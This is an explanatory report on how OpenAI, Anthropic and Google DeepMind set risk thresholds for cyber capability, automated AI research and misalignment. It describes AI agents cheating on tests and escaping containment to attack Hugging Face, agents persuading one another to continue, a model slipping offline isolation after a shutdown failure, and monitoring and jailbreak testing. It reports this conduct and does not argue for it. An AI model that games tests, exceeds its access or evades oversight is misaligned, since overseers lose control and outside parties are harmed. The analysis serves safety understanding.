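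A refusal rate of 91.5% would be inadequate alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 prompts would have about an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that can block an answer as the model produces it, and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks itself, found new ones that got the model to help develop exploits, and added protections against them. Four outside companies then attacked the safeguards with more information than an ordinary user would have. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which include whether the jailbroken model is still capable enough to be useful.

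Another monitor checks for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions and can pause or end a task. It runs while the model works and doesn't approve each action beforehand, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It also can't automatically pause some tasks that customers run through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which weakens this safeguard against the model's own misbehaviour.

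### What the restrictions cost defenders

OpenAI's restrictions block many of the people who would use Astra to fix software. A security team often needs to write a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests for such exploits and 7.4% of requests for help with red-teaming, in which a team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

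Approved defenders can avoid much of this through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted security work. With that access, Astra completed 92% of requests for test exploits, 76.9% of those for red-teaming, and all of those for finding, analysing and patching flaws. It still completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work, much of which fell outside the programme's purpose.

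The restrictions are therefore well targeted for those who have Daybreak Blue, but at launch OpenAI gave it only to a small group of testers, with plans to expand access in stages. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on weaknesses in their own systems. The monitors may also interrupt people whose work has nothing to do with security, especially during long agent runs.

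A volunteer who maintains small but widely used software may find it harder than a large bank to prove their identity and wait for approval, although OpenAI lets individuals apply for access. Attackers who already have a similar model without restrictions gain an advantage every week that a defender waits.

### Why OpenAI could release a Critical model

OpenAI's framework allows the release of Critical models as long as safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership.

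The argument for this rule is that capability differs from risk. OpenAI measured what Astra could do with tools, time and few restrictions, but the public gets a model that refuses most requests for exploits. If the safeguards work, a ban would deprive defenders of a useful tool and do little to reduce the danger. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told Axios that these abilities "can and will help defenders find and fix serious weaknesses". A ban would also give a company a strong reason not to conclude that its model was Critical. OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical even though it could have cited Irregular's finding on hardened targets to argue otherwise.

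Delaying a release may also help only briefly. AISI found that recent open-weight models match the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. On that schedule, open models would catch up with Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns that the finding may not predict how quickly open models will match more recent jumps in ability. But if the gap is anywhere near that short, defenders need to use that time to find and fix as many flaws as possible.

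The argument against the rule is that "sufficiently" can mean whatever the company decides. In 2025, OpenAI had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. In August and September 2026, it worked out the requirements, built the missing protections, tested them and judged that Astra had passed, in under four weeks. Some of the work had begun with earlier models, so the short schedule doesn't prove carelessness. But the company set the standard when it had a finished product waiting, which thresholds are supposed to prevent.

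Mistakes at this level could also be very hard to reverse. If a jailbreak or a theft gave attackers Astra's full ability, they could collect zero-days in many systems before anyone noticed. OpenAI could close the jailbreak, but the attackers would still know about the flaws. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's original version, Mowshowitz wrote that the Critical thresholds seemed too high, because "if you get this wrong all could be lost". The Astra case supports part of that criticism, because the work that OpenAI halted in August had been running with weaker protection before anyone knew how capable the model was.

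Allowing for safeguards is sensible, since a ban based only on capability would treat a well-protected model and an unprotected one alike. The weaker part of the rule is that the same company writes the standard for safeguards and decides whether it has met it. Requiring an outside reviewer to agree before a Critical model's release would address this without banning such models outright. The evidence for misuse safeguards would be the easiest to review, because outside testers can attack them directly. Reviewers would find it harder to judge whether Astra would stay within its limits in untested situations.

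### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind handle cyber risk

Anthropic's table of capability thresholds has no row for cyber capabilities, although its models are among the strongest in this area. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found it more capable than earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. In June, Anthropic released what Axios calls a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

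Anthropic thus restricted a cyber-capable model without having a threshold that required it to. This approach lets a company respond as soon as an ability looks worrying, without first settling whether a target was hardened enough to count. But Anthropic has not published a level of cyber capability at which it must act. If it loosened the restrictions on a later model, outsiders could object but could not show that it had broken a rule about cyber capability.

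Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model's help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm at a severe scale. As with weapons, this is partly a risk threshold. A model that helped thousands of ordinary criminals attack poorly protected hospitals could cross it without being able to break into a hardened browser. Under OpenAI's framework, the same model would probably be rated High. Google can release a model that crosses its threshold if the company accepts the safety case.

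### The attacks of autumn 2026

The attacks that followed Astra's release looked much more like the danger OpenAI describes at High than at Critical. In early November, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Horne said AI could find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a once unimaginable scale, but had not invented new ways to attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Developers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

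Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and lowering their costs. Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and they exploited only known weaknesses. The NCSC added that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get.

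Nothing in these reports links the rise to Astra, though the two came at about the same time. A Critical threshold for a company's best model could have done little to prevent the attacks, because the attackers didn't need zero-days and often didn't need that company's model. Stopping illegal resale would help with closed models, but for open models, organisations mostly have to rely on fixing known flaws before attackers exploit them.

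Attackers' current methods may not remain the main problem for long. On 1 December, the NCSC published a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise, a simulated network in which the testers had planted no flaw. Success in such a simulation doesn't show that a model could defeat a real organisation's defenders. AISI noted that its earlier exercises had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The NCSC nonetheless advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, which many find difficult even when they know about the flaw.

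## Automating AI research

Companies set thresholds for automated AI research because faster research could bring models to every other threshold before anyone has built the safeguards, even though the research itself need not hurt anyone. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Some outside analysts disagreed.

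Safeguards and tests can take months to prepare. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, mentions economic models in which automation produces in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate. At that speed, a company might need new protections against weapons, cyberattack and loss of control at once, and a test result could be out of date before testers finished writing it up. OpenAI warns that its oversight might no longer be good enough to find new risks or to keep the AI under human control.

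Anthropic's threshold covers automated research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) limits testing to AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits the models' current strengths.

### Three companies' definitions

The table gives the thresholds in brief. The Google DeepMind entries follow its 2025 framework.

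| Company and level | What reaches it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
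| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation |

OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation. At the Critical pace, a step like that would have to take about four weeks. If "several months" means four, the company would have built about four new generations before it met that condition. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and offers the superhuman research agent as a leading one, but it doesn't say what an agent would have to do to count as superhuman.

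For models that reach its High threshold in this area, OpenAI requires only stronger security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a commentary, considers the threshold low enough because models below it aren't frightening in this area, but tentatively favors also requiring safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a High model internally. That would be sensible, because a research model does most of its work in-house, with access to code and experiments, and could cause harm there without being stolen.

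### Why 9 becomes 81

Anthropic's replacement test is demanding. A model that did 95% of the research but needed people to choose the experiments would fail it, even if the company's progress had sped up enormously. The acceleration test is there for such cases, and it has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen, over at least three model generations, without much help from AI.
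- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Double the rate" means two years of ordinary progress in one year. In the illustrative year described earlier, compute and efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Gains multiply from year to year, so two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and a company that achieves this in one year has doubled its rate. An 18-fold gain in one year would be only about 1.3 times the baseline pace. On the same baseline, OpenAI's Critical level, at five times the 2024 pace, would mean a gain of about 59,000-fold in a year (9^5).

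Anthropic warns against confusing this with doubling researchers' productivity. Automation does not directly speed up growth in compute, so if compute still triples each year, efficiency has to improve 27-fold in a year instead of threefold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. A 27-fold improvement would normally take three years.

Even tripling the speed of those gains takes much more than triple the labour, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. The speed of discovery then grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour, and doubling the labour speeds up discovery by a factor of about 1.4. With doubled labour, efficiency would improve 4.7-fold in the year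 and capabilities about 14-fold, which is only 1.2 times the baseline pace.

Cotra estimates that a doubling would initially take four to nine times the old level of labour, and perhaps ten times after some months, because the easiest ideas are found first and each new one takes more work. Ten times the labour here is closer to giving each researcher ten days of working time per calendar day than to hiring ten times as many researchers, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and much of it depends on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If experiments limit progress more than labour does, a doubling would take even more labour.

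### The ruling on steady progress

Anthropic has revised this test twice since its February 2026 rewrite. In April it changed how it would decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, and described the revision as mostly clarification with some substantive changes. In July it ruled that AI would not cross the threshold if it only kept progress from slowing down, so that research moved much faster than it would without AI but no faster than before.

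Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI tools, but AI keeps it at ninefold. By the policy's arithmetic, AI has doubled the rate of progress, because two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain. Under the July ruling, the company is still below the threshold.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further. If other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, there could be a strong argument for expecting the rate of progress to stay steady. Safety teams would then have as much time for each generation of models as before. The ruling also makes the test easier to apply, because a company can measure its actual rate of progress but can only guess what the rate would have been without AI.

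The main objection is that the balance may not last. If a chip shortage were holding progress back and then ended, the accumulated effect of automation would appear all at once, in a company that had not crossed any threshold. Steady progress can also hide a growing dependence on AI. In Cotra's model, AI has to contribute ever more labour to maintain a faster pace, because new ideas keep getting harder to find. Some of the dangers come from that dependence rather than from speed. Anthropic warns that AI systems at this threshold might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and be capable of manipulating the evidence. The same could be true at a company progressing at a steady pace.

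The ruling makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it leaves a gap below that threshold. Anthropic used to have a lower threshold that would have helped fill it. In March 2025, Anthropic separated the full automation of entry-level research work from dramatic acceleration and gave each its own safeguards. The current policy has only the higher threshold, though Anthropic says in it that adding earlier or more easily measured ones "may be sensible".

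### Tests of research engineering

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below High for self-improvement in September 2026. The system card's most informative test uses 41 bugs that arose in OpenAI's own research experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. OpenAI says this is a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but below its indicative threshold for High. The test also includes six tasks in which a model must rediscover misbehaviour that OpenAI found in real experiments, without being told what to look for.

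Four other tests cover different parts of the work:

- **KernelGen 1P** asks for fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra performs strongly.
- **NanoGPT** gives the model one processor and asks it to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the training time it saves. The best human solution saves 72.38%, and Astra did better than Sol.
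- **PostTrainBench Lite** allows five hours to improve a small open model. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means matching a version that has already been trained to follow instructions.
- **MLE-Bench Revised** has 72 problems from machine-learning competitions, including some from 2026.

All of these tasks have a clear goal and can be scored quickly. In real research, people also have to decide which questions are worth the computing time. OpenAI notes that success on NanoGPT doesn't show that a model could design and run training at the scale of a frontier model.

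The tests also don't measure how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers, which is how the company defines High. OpenAI could estimate that from the researchers' work. A colleague who could fix three-quarters of the bugs that had held up experienced researchers for hours or days would seem much like a capable research engineer, so Astra's rating depends heavily on where OpenAI set the indicative threshold.

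METR found a similar pattern when it tested Mythos 5.2 before release. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, based mainly on Mythos's performance on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT task and on information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. That supports Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.2 has not met the replacement test.

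### Surveys and code

Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about how much the models help them. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February 2026 risk report, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument did not account for the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation.

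Anthropic staff now informally report that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive, according to Cotra, who notes that this is close to the estimate of tenfold labour. Both numbers are rough. But if the true figure is even half what staff report, Claude helps Anthropic's researchers far more than the one mid-career assistant each that OpenAI uses to describe its High threshold.

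The share of code that AI writes is easier to count, and is now more than half at the leading companies, but it is a poor guide to the speed of research. If writing code takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI writes all the code in no time, the researcher still has to do the other 60%, so the work goes about 1.7 times as fast. The gain is smaller if the researcher has to check the code.

### Capability indexes

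A capabilities index comes closest to measuring what Anthropic's acceleration test describes, because it tracks the results of research rather than the effort. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one such index, and the best score on it had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 beat that trend in November 2026 with a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's score from about two months earlier. The trend would have produced a gain of between two and three points in that time. One release is not enough to establish a new trend, and an index of results can't show how much of a gain came from automation.

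METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, trying to answer both questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

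On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

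*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of this acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These estimates rest partly on private evidence, and much of the public evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

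### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic has answered no to this question with every major release. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers and on the expected trendline. In July, it found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers and did not meet the test for acceleration. It reached much the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September.

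In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

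METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, it decided that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the company's decision on biological weapons for the same model but objected to this one because METR's estimate had come out only days before. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, also concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks progress has about doubled, plausibly because of AI. Cotra's summary of the test omits the third condition, that the trend seems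 likely to lead to even greater acceleration, but Cotra does expect automation to keep speeding researchers up.

The numbers give Anthropic a reasonable case. The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, and the figure for all developers is much lower. The policy also sets the baseline at the fastest extended progress Anthropic saw without much help from AI, whereas METR used the overall rate of progress across a 19-month period. If Anthropic's fastest period exceeded that rate, the acceleration by the policy's measure is below METR's figure.

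But the evidence doesn't rule out a doubling, and in 2025 that kind of doubt was enough for Anthropic to strengthen its protections on Claude Opus 4. For automated research, the current policy counts the threshold as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 would satisfy the doubling condition under the 2025 approach but not under the current one. The 2025 approach seems better suited to a threshold meant to give early warning, especially since the other two conditions look easier to meet. Automation only has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, and METR saw nothing obvious that would stop the acceleration from growing.

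What happens after the threshold is crossed matters more than the exact date of crossing. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit an obstacle. In Cotra's model, which contains one such obstacle, the acceleration fades unless AI adds labour faster than ideas get harder to find.

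### Oversight of automated research

Safeguards for this threshold have to work inside the AI company, because a model can speed up research without any outside customer using it. Anthropic's risk reports must therefore cover any unreleased model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model's risks from automated research are significantly greater than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

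Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development activity, a state it calls "eyes on everything". AI would search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from the published constitution that shapes Anthropic's models. No human team could read that much material, so using AI is probably unavoidable. But Anthropic would then be relying on one model to report another's misconduct, and a research agent might try to sabotage its successors. Anthropic has a separate threshold for such sabotage.

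A model that can automate AI research has to be secured against states, because anyone who stole it would gain a research workforce as well as the model's existing abilities. Anthropic promises ambitious and possibly unconventional projects to protect its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. It recommends SL4 security for the whole industry. It also calls for controls on insiders that would bind even a company's chief executive, because internal tools have fewer restrictions than public products.

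Crossing the threshold could also oblige Anthropic to slow down, but only in certain competitive situations. If it had clear evidence that no rival would soon have a comparable model, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. If all its rivals at this level could make such an argument, it would delay until its own protections were at least as good. If some rivals were close behind with weak protections, neither commitment would apply, although Anthropic says it might pause anyway. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but also lets it relax safeguards in some cases after a rival's release.

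Anthropic's policy can also require an external review at this threshold. The reviewers get a version with almost nothing redacted and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They must also say whether the redactions are justified and whether any of their disagreements depend on the redacted material.

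METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a voluntary trial of something similar. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair reason, since an account of how AI speeds up research can help other developers do the same. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The public has to take the rest on trust, including the reasons for thinking that AI accounts for most of the acceleration.

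Faster research also makes reviews on a fixed schedule less effective. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If its models now improve twice as fast, each report has to cover progress that used to take six to twelve months. This is one argument for proposals to pace AI development.

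## Acting against the developer or outside its control

Thresholds for weapons and cyberattack are mostly based on how much a model would help a person who wants to cause harm. Sabotage and loss of control don't require such a person, and the danger depends on what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what its developer gives it access to. A very capable model may be safe if it reliably follows its instructions, or if it has no tools to act with. All three factors played a part in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test that was supposed to keep them offline.

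### Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. A system meets the threshold if these conditions together make it plausible that it could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

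Anthropic lists this under the heading "capability or usage threshold", and usage matters more here than for any of its other thresholds. Suppose a company uses a model to summarise customer complaints, then lets the same model write the training code for its successor. The company may have crossed the threshold even though the model is no more capable than before. This could happen between releases, when nobody is running capability tests. The company could go back below the threshold by withdrawing the model's permissions.

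For now, Anthropic is mainly concerned about sabotage inside large AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Any resulting catastrophe might come much later and involve a different model. Anthropic expects the threshold to eventually apply to AI in government and other high-stakes settings.

The threshold concerns what a system could do "if directed toward this goal", whether deliberately or inadvertently, so a company can't stay below it by pointing to its model's good behaviour. That evidence counts at the next step, when Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument can rest mostly on what the model can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would need some combination of restricted access, code review,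 monitoring, tests showing that the model could not commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive people. The focus on unnoticed sabotage makes sense because a company can often repair damage it knows about.

Anthropic itself commits to using its regular risk reports to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the industry but doesn't guarantee this, partly because AI may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also gives no figures for "highly relied on" or "extensive access", so outsiders would struggle to show that a company had crossed the threshold.

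### Autonomous replication and other warning signs

Autonomous replication means a model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps itself running there. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required ASL-3 protections for a model that showed early signs of this ability. The October 2024 revision turned replication into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but the safeguards would not become mandatory. The 2026 table of thresholds has no row for replication.

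The change is defensible because self-replication does no harm on its own, and a model capable of it would probably have broader skills that other thresholds cover. But a developer could not recall an escaped model, just as it could not recall stolen weights. Replication is also easier to measure than heavy reliance or a capacity for subterfuge, because it is a fairly definite ability that testers can break into safe practice tasks.

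OpenAI's framework classes replication and undermining safeguards as Research Categories, which have no High or Critical levels. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for them. Fifteen months later, when OpenAI's models undermined its safeguards for days, the framework still had no High or Critical level for that behavior.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework comes closer to a graded scale, with two levels for "instrumental reasoning", which here means a model's ability to understand its situation and act stealthily. A model reaches the first level if Google cannot rule out that, without extra protections, the model would significantly undermine human control. The second level is for models that could do this even if Google monitored their chain of thought.

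These levels at least connect a model's abilities to the safeguard that would stop working, but they take little account of what the model has access to. A stealthy model with no tools would reach the same level as one that runs a data centre, while Anthropic's threshold would separate them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities and relied on controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had never planned to release. The models obtained limited private data from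 Hugging Face. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they kept going because they believed the scoring also checked how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check this, so the intrusion gained them nothing on the test.

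Some of the agents declined to take part. Another recognised that it shouldn't attack real infrastructure and paused, then continued after a different agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI concluded that its agents adopted goals from one another too readily.

The models were capable enough to find and exploit unknown flaws, and they had more access than OpenAI realised. OpenAI later found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Such behaviour also depends on the setting. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT.

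OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July did not grasp its significance. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and the company connected the two events the next day. OpenAI had not applied its chain-of-thought monitoring to these tests, and it estimates that its newer system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

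OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It was far less serious than the sabotage described in Anthropic's threshold, because people discovered it and could repair the damage. But it shows that a developer may notice what its own models are doing only after others do, which matters for a threshold about unnoticed sabotage.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during testing, after accidentally being given internet access. Axios distinguishes this from escaping a test environment, though the distinction probably matters little to the affected organisations.

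### The August and September pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI did not restart its largest planned training run until 28 August. It continued some smaller-scale work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

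OpenAI gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework had a rule for Critical models but no comparable trigger for a model that acted against the company's wishes. OpenAI concluded that it needed "a broader approach" that would build on the framework and extend beyond it. It strengthened the isolation of its research systems, expanded monitoring, and began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

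Another failure followed on 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted. A research model that was supposed to be offline gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

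OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new training run with further work on alignment.

Asking a chatbot for help is much less alarming than breaking into a company, and OpenAI detected the request in minutes instead of days. But the model escaped after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its containment, and OpenAI then failed to stop it promptly, which limited the value of the faster alert.

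OpenAI described its revised approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. It now trains frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

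### What could support a safety case

During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more demanding rule for training, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power.

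*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, explains that the guidelines also have someone from another team write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. The training team must respond to it. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run. These rules provide a check on an overconfident team, though everyone with a veto works for the company.

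*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to "a given context", which is especially important for misalignment. A safety case for running a model in an isolated environment may depend on that isolation, and would not justify giving the same model access to the company's source code.

The hardest part is providing evidence of what a model tends to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three main sources of evidence, each of which has weaknesses: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which investigators try to bring out bad behaviour.

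After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest tasks from the same cyber test, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result did not carry over to AISI's simulated hacking exercises, where it sometimes attacked outside targets.

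Even a model that passes every test could misbehave at the scale on which companies now run models. If a model misbehaves in none of 500 independent tests, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, about 60 agents would misbehave in a group of 10,000, the number OpenAI has used together on a mathematics problem. The Hugging Face incident also showed that one agent can persuade another. A safety case for a large group of agents therefore needs tests of the group.

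Records from training and everyday use are less artificial than tests and can show trends, such as the rise in cheating before the Hugging Face incident. But a developer gets this evidence only after the model has started acting, and only if someone recognises what it means. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after the model worked around restrictions. Each step could look acceptable on its own, even though the sequence led to something the company would not have approved.

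Adversarial audits suit a model that behaves well under ordinary conditions, since investigators can keep changing the situation until something goes wrong. If they find nothing, how far that result can be trusted depends on their skill and access. Their work is more convincing if they can also find faults deliberately planted in a practice model, which shows that their methods can detect at least some hidden problems.

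No combination of these methods can yet prove that a model will never act against its developer. A credible safety case would have to show that the remaining safeguards would keep the damage small and visible even if the evidence about the model's tendencies is wrong. The developer of a weak model can base much of that argument on the model's lack of ability. Astra can find unknown flaws in well-defended software, so OpenAI has to rely more on restricting the model's access and being able to stop it.

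### Oversight before release

Companies designed most of the safeguards in their policies around a model's release, when millions of people can start using it. That timing makes sense for preventing misuse, but a model can act against its developer as soon as it has tools, which can be before release. The main model in the Hugging Face incident would never have reached a release review.

OpenAI describes the move from research to internal use as a major change in risk. Employees start using the model for real work, and it can gain access to the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure. An outside review at this point would cover the systems that most concern Anthropic, before the model could influence its successors or the company's safety research.

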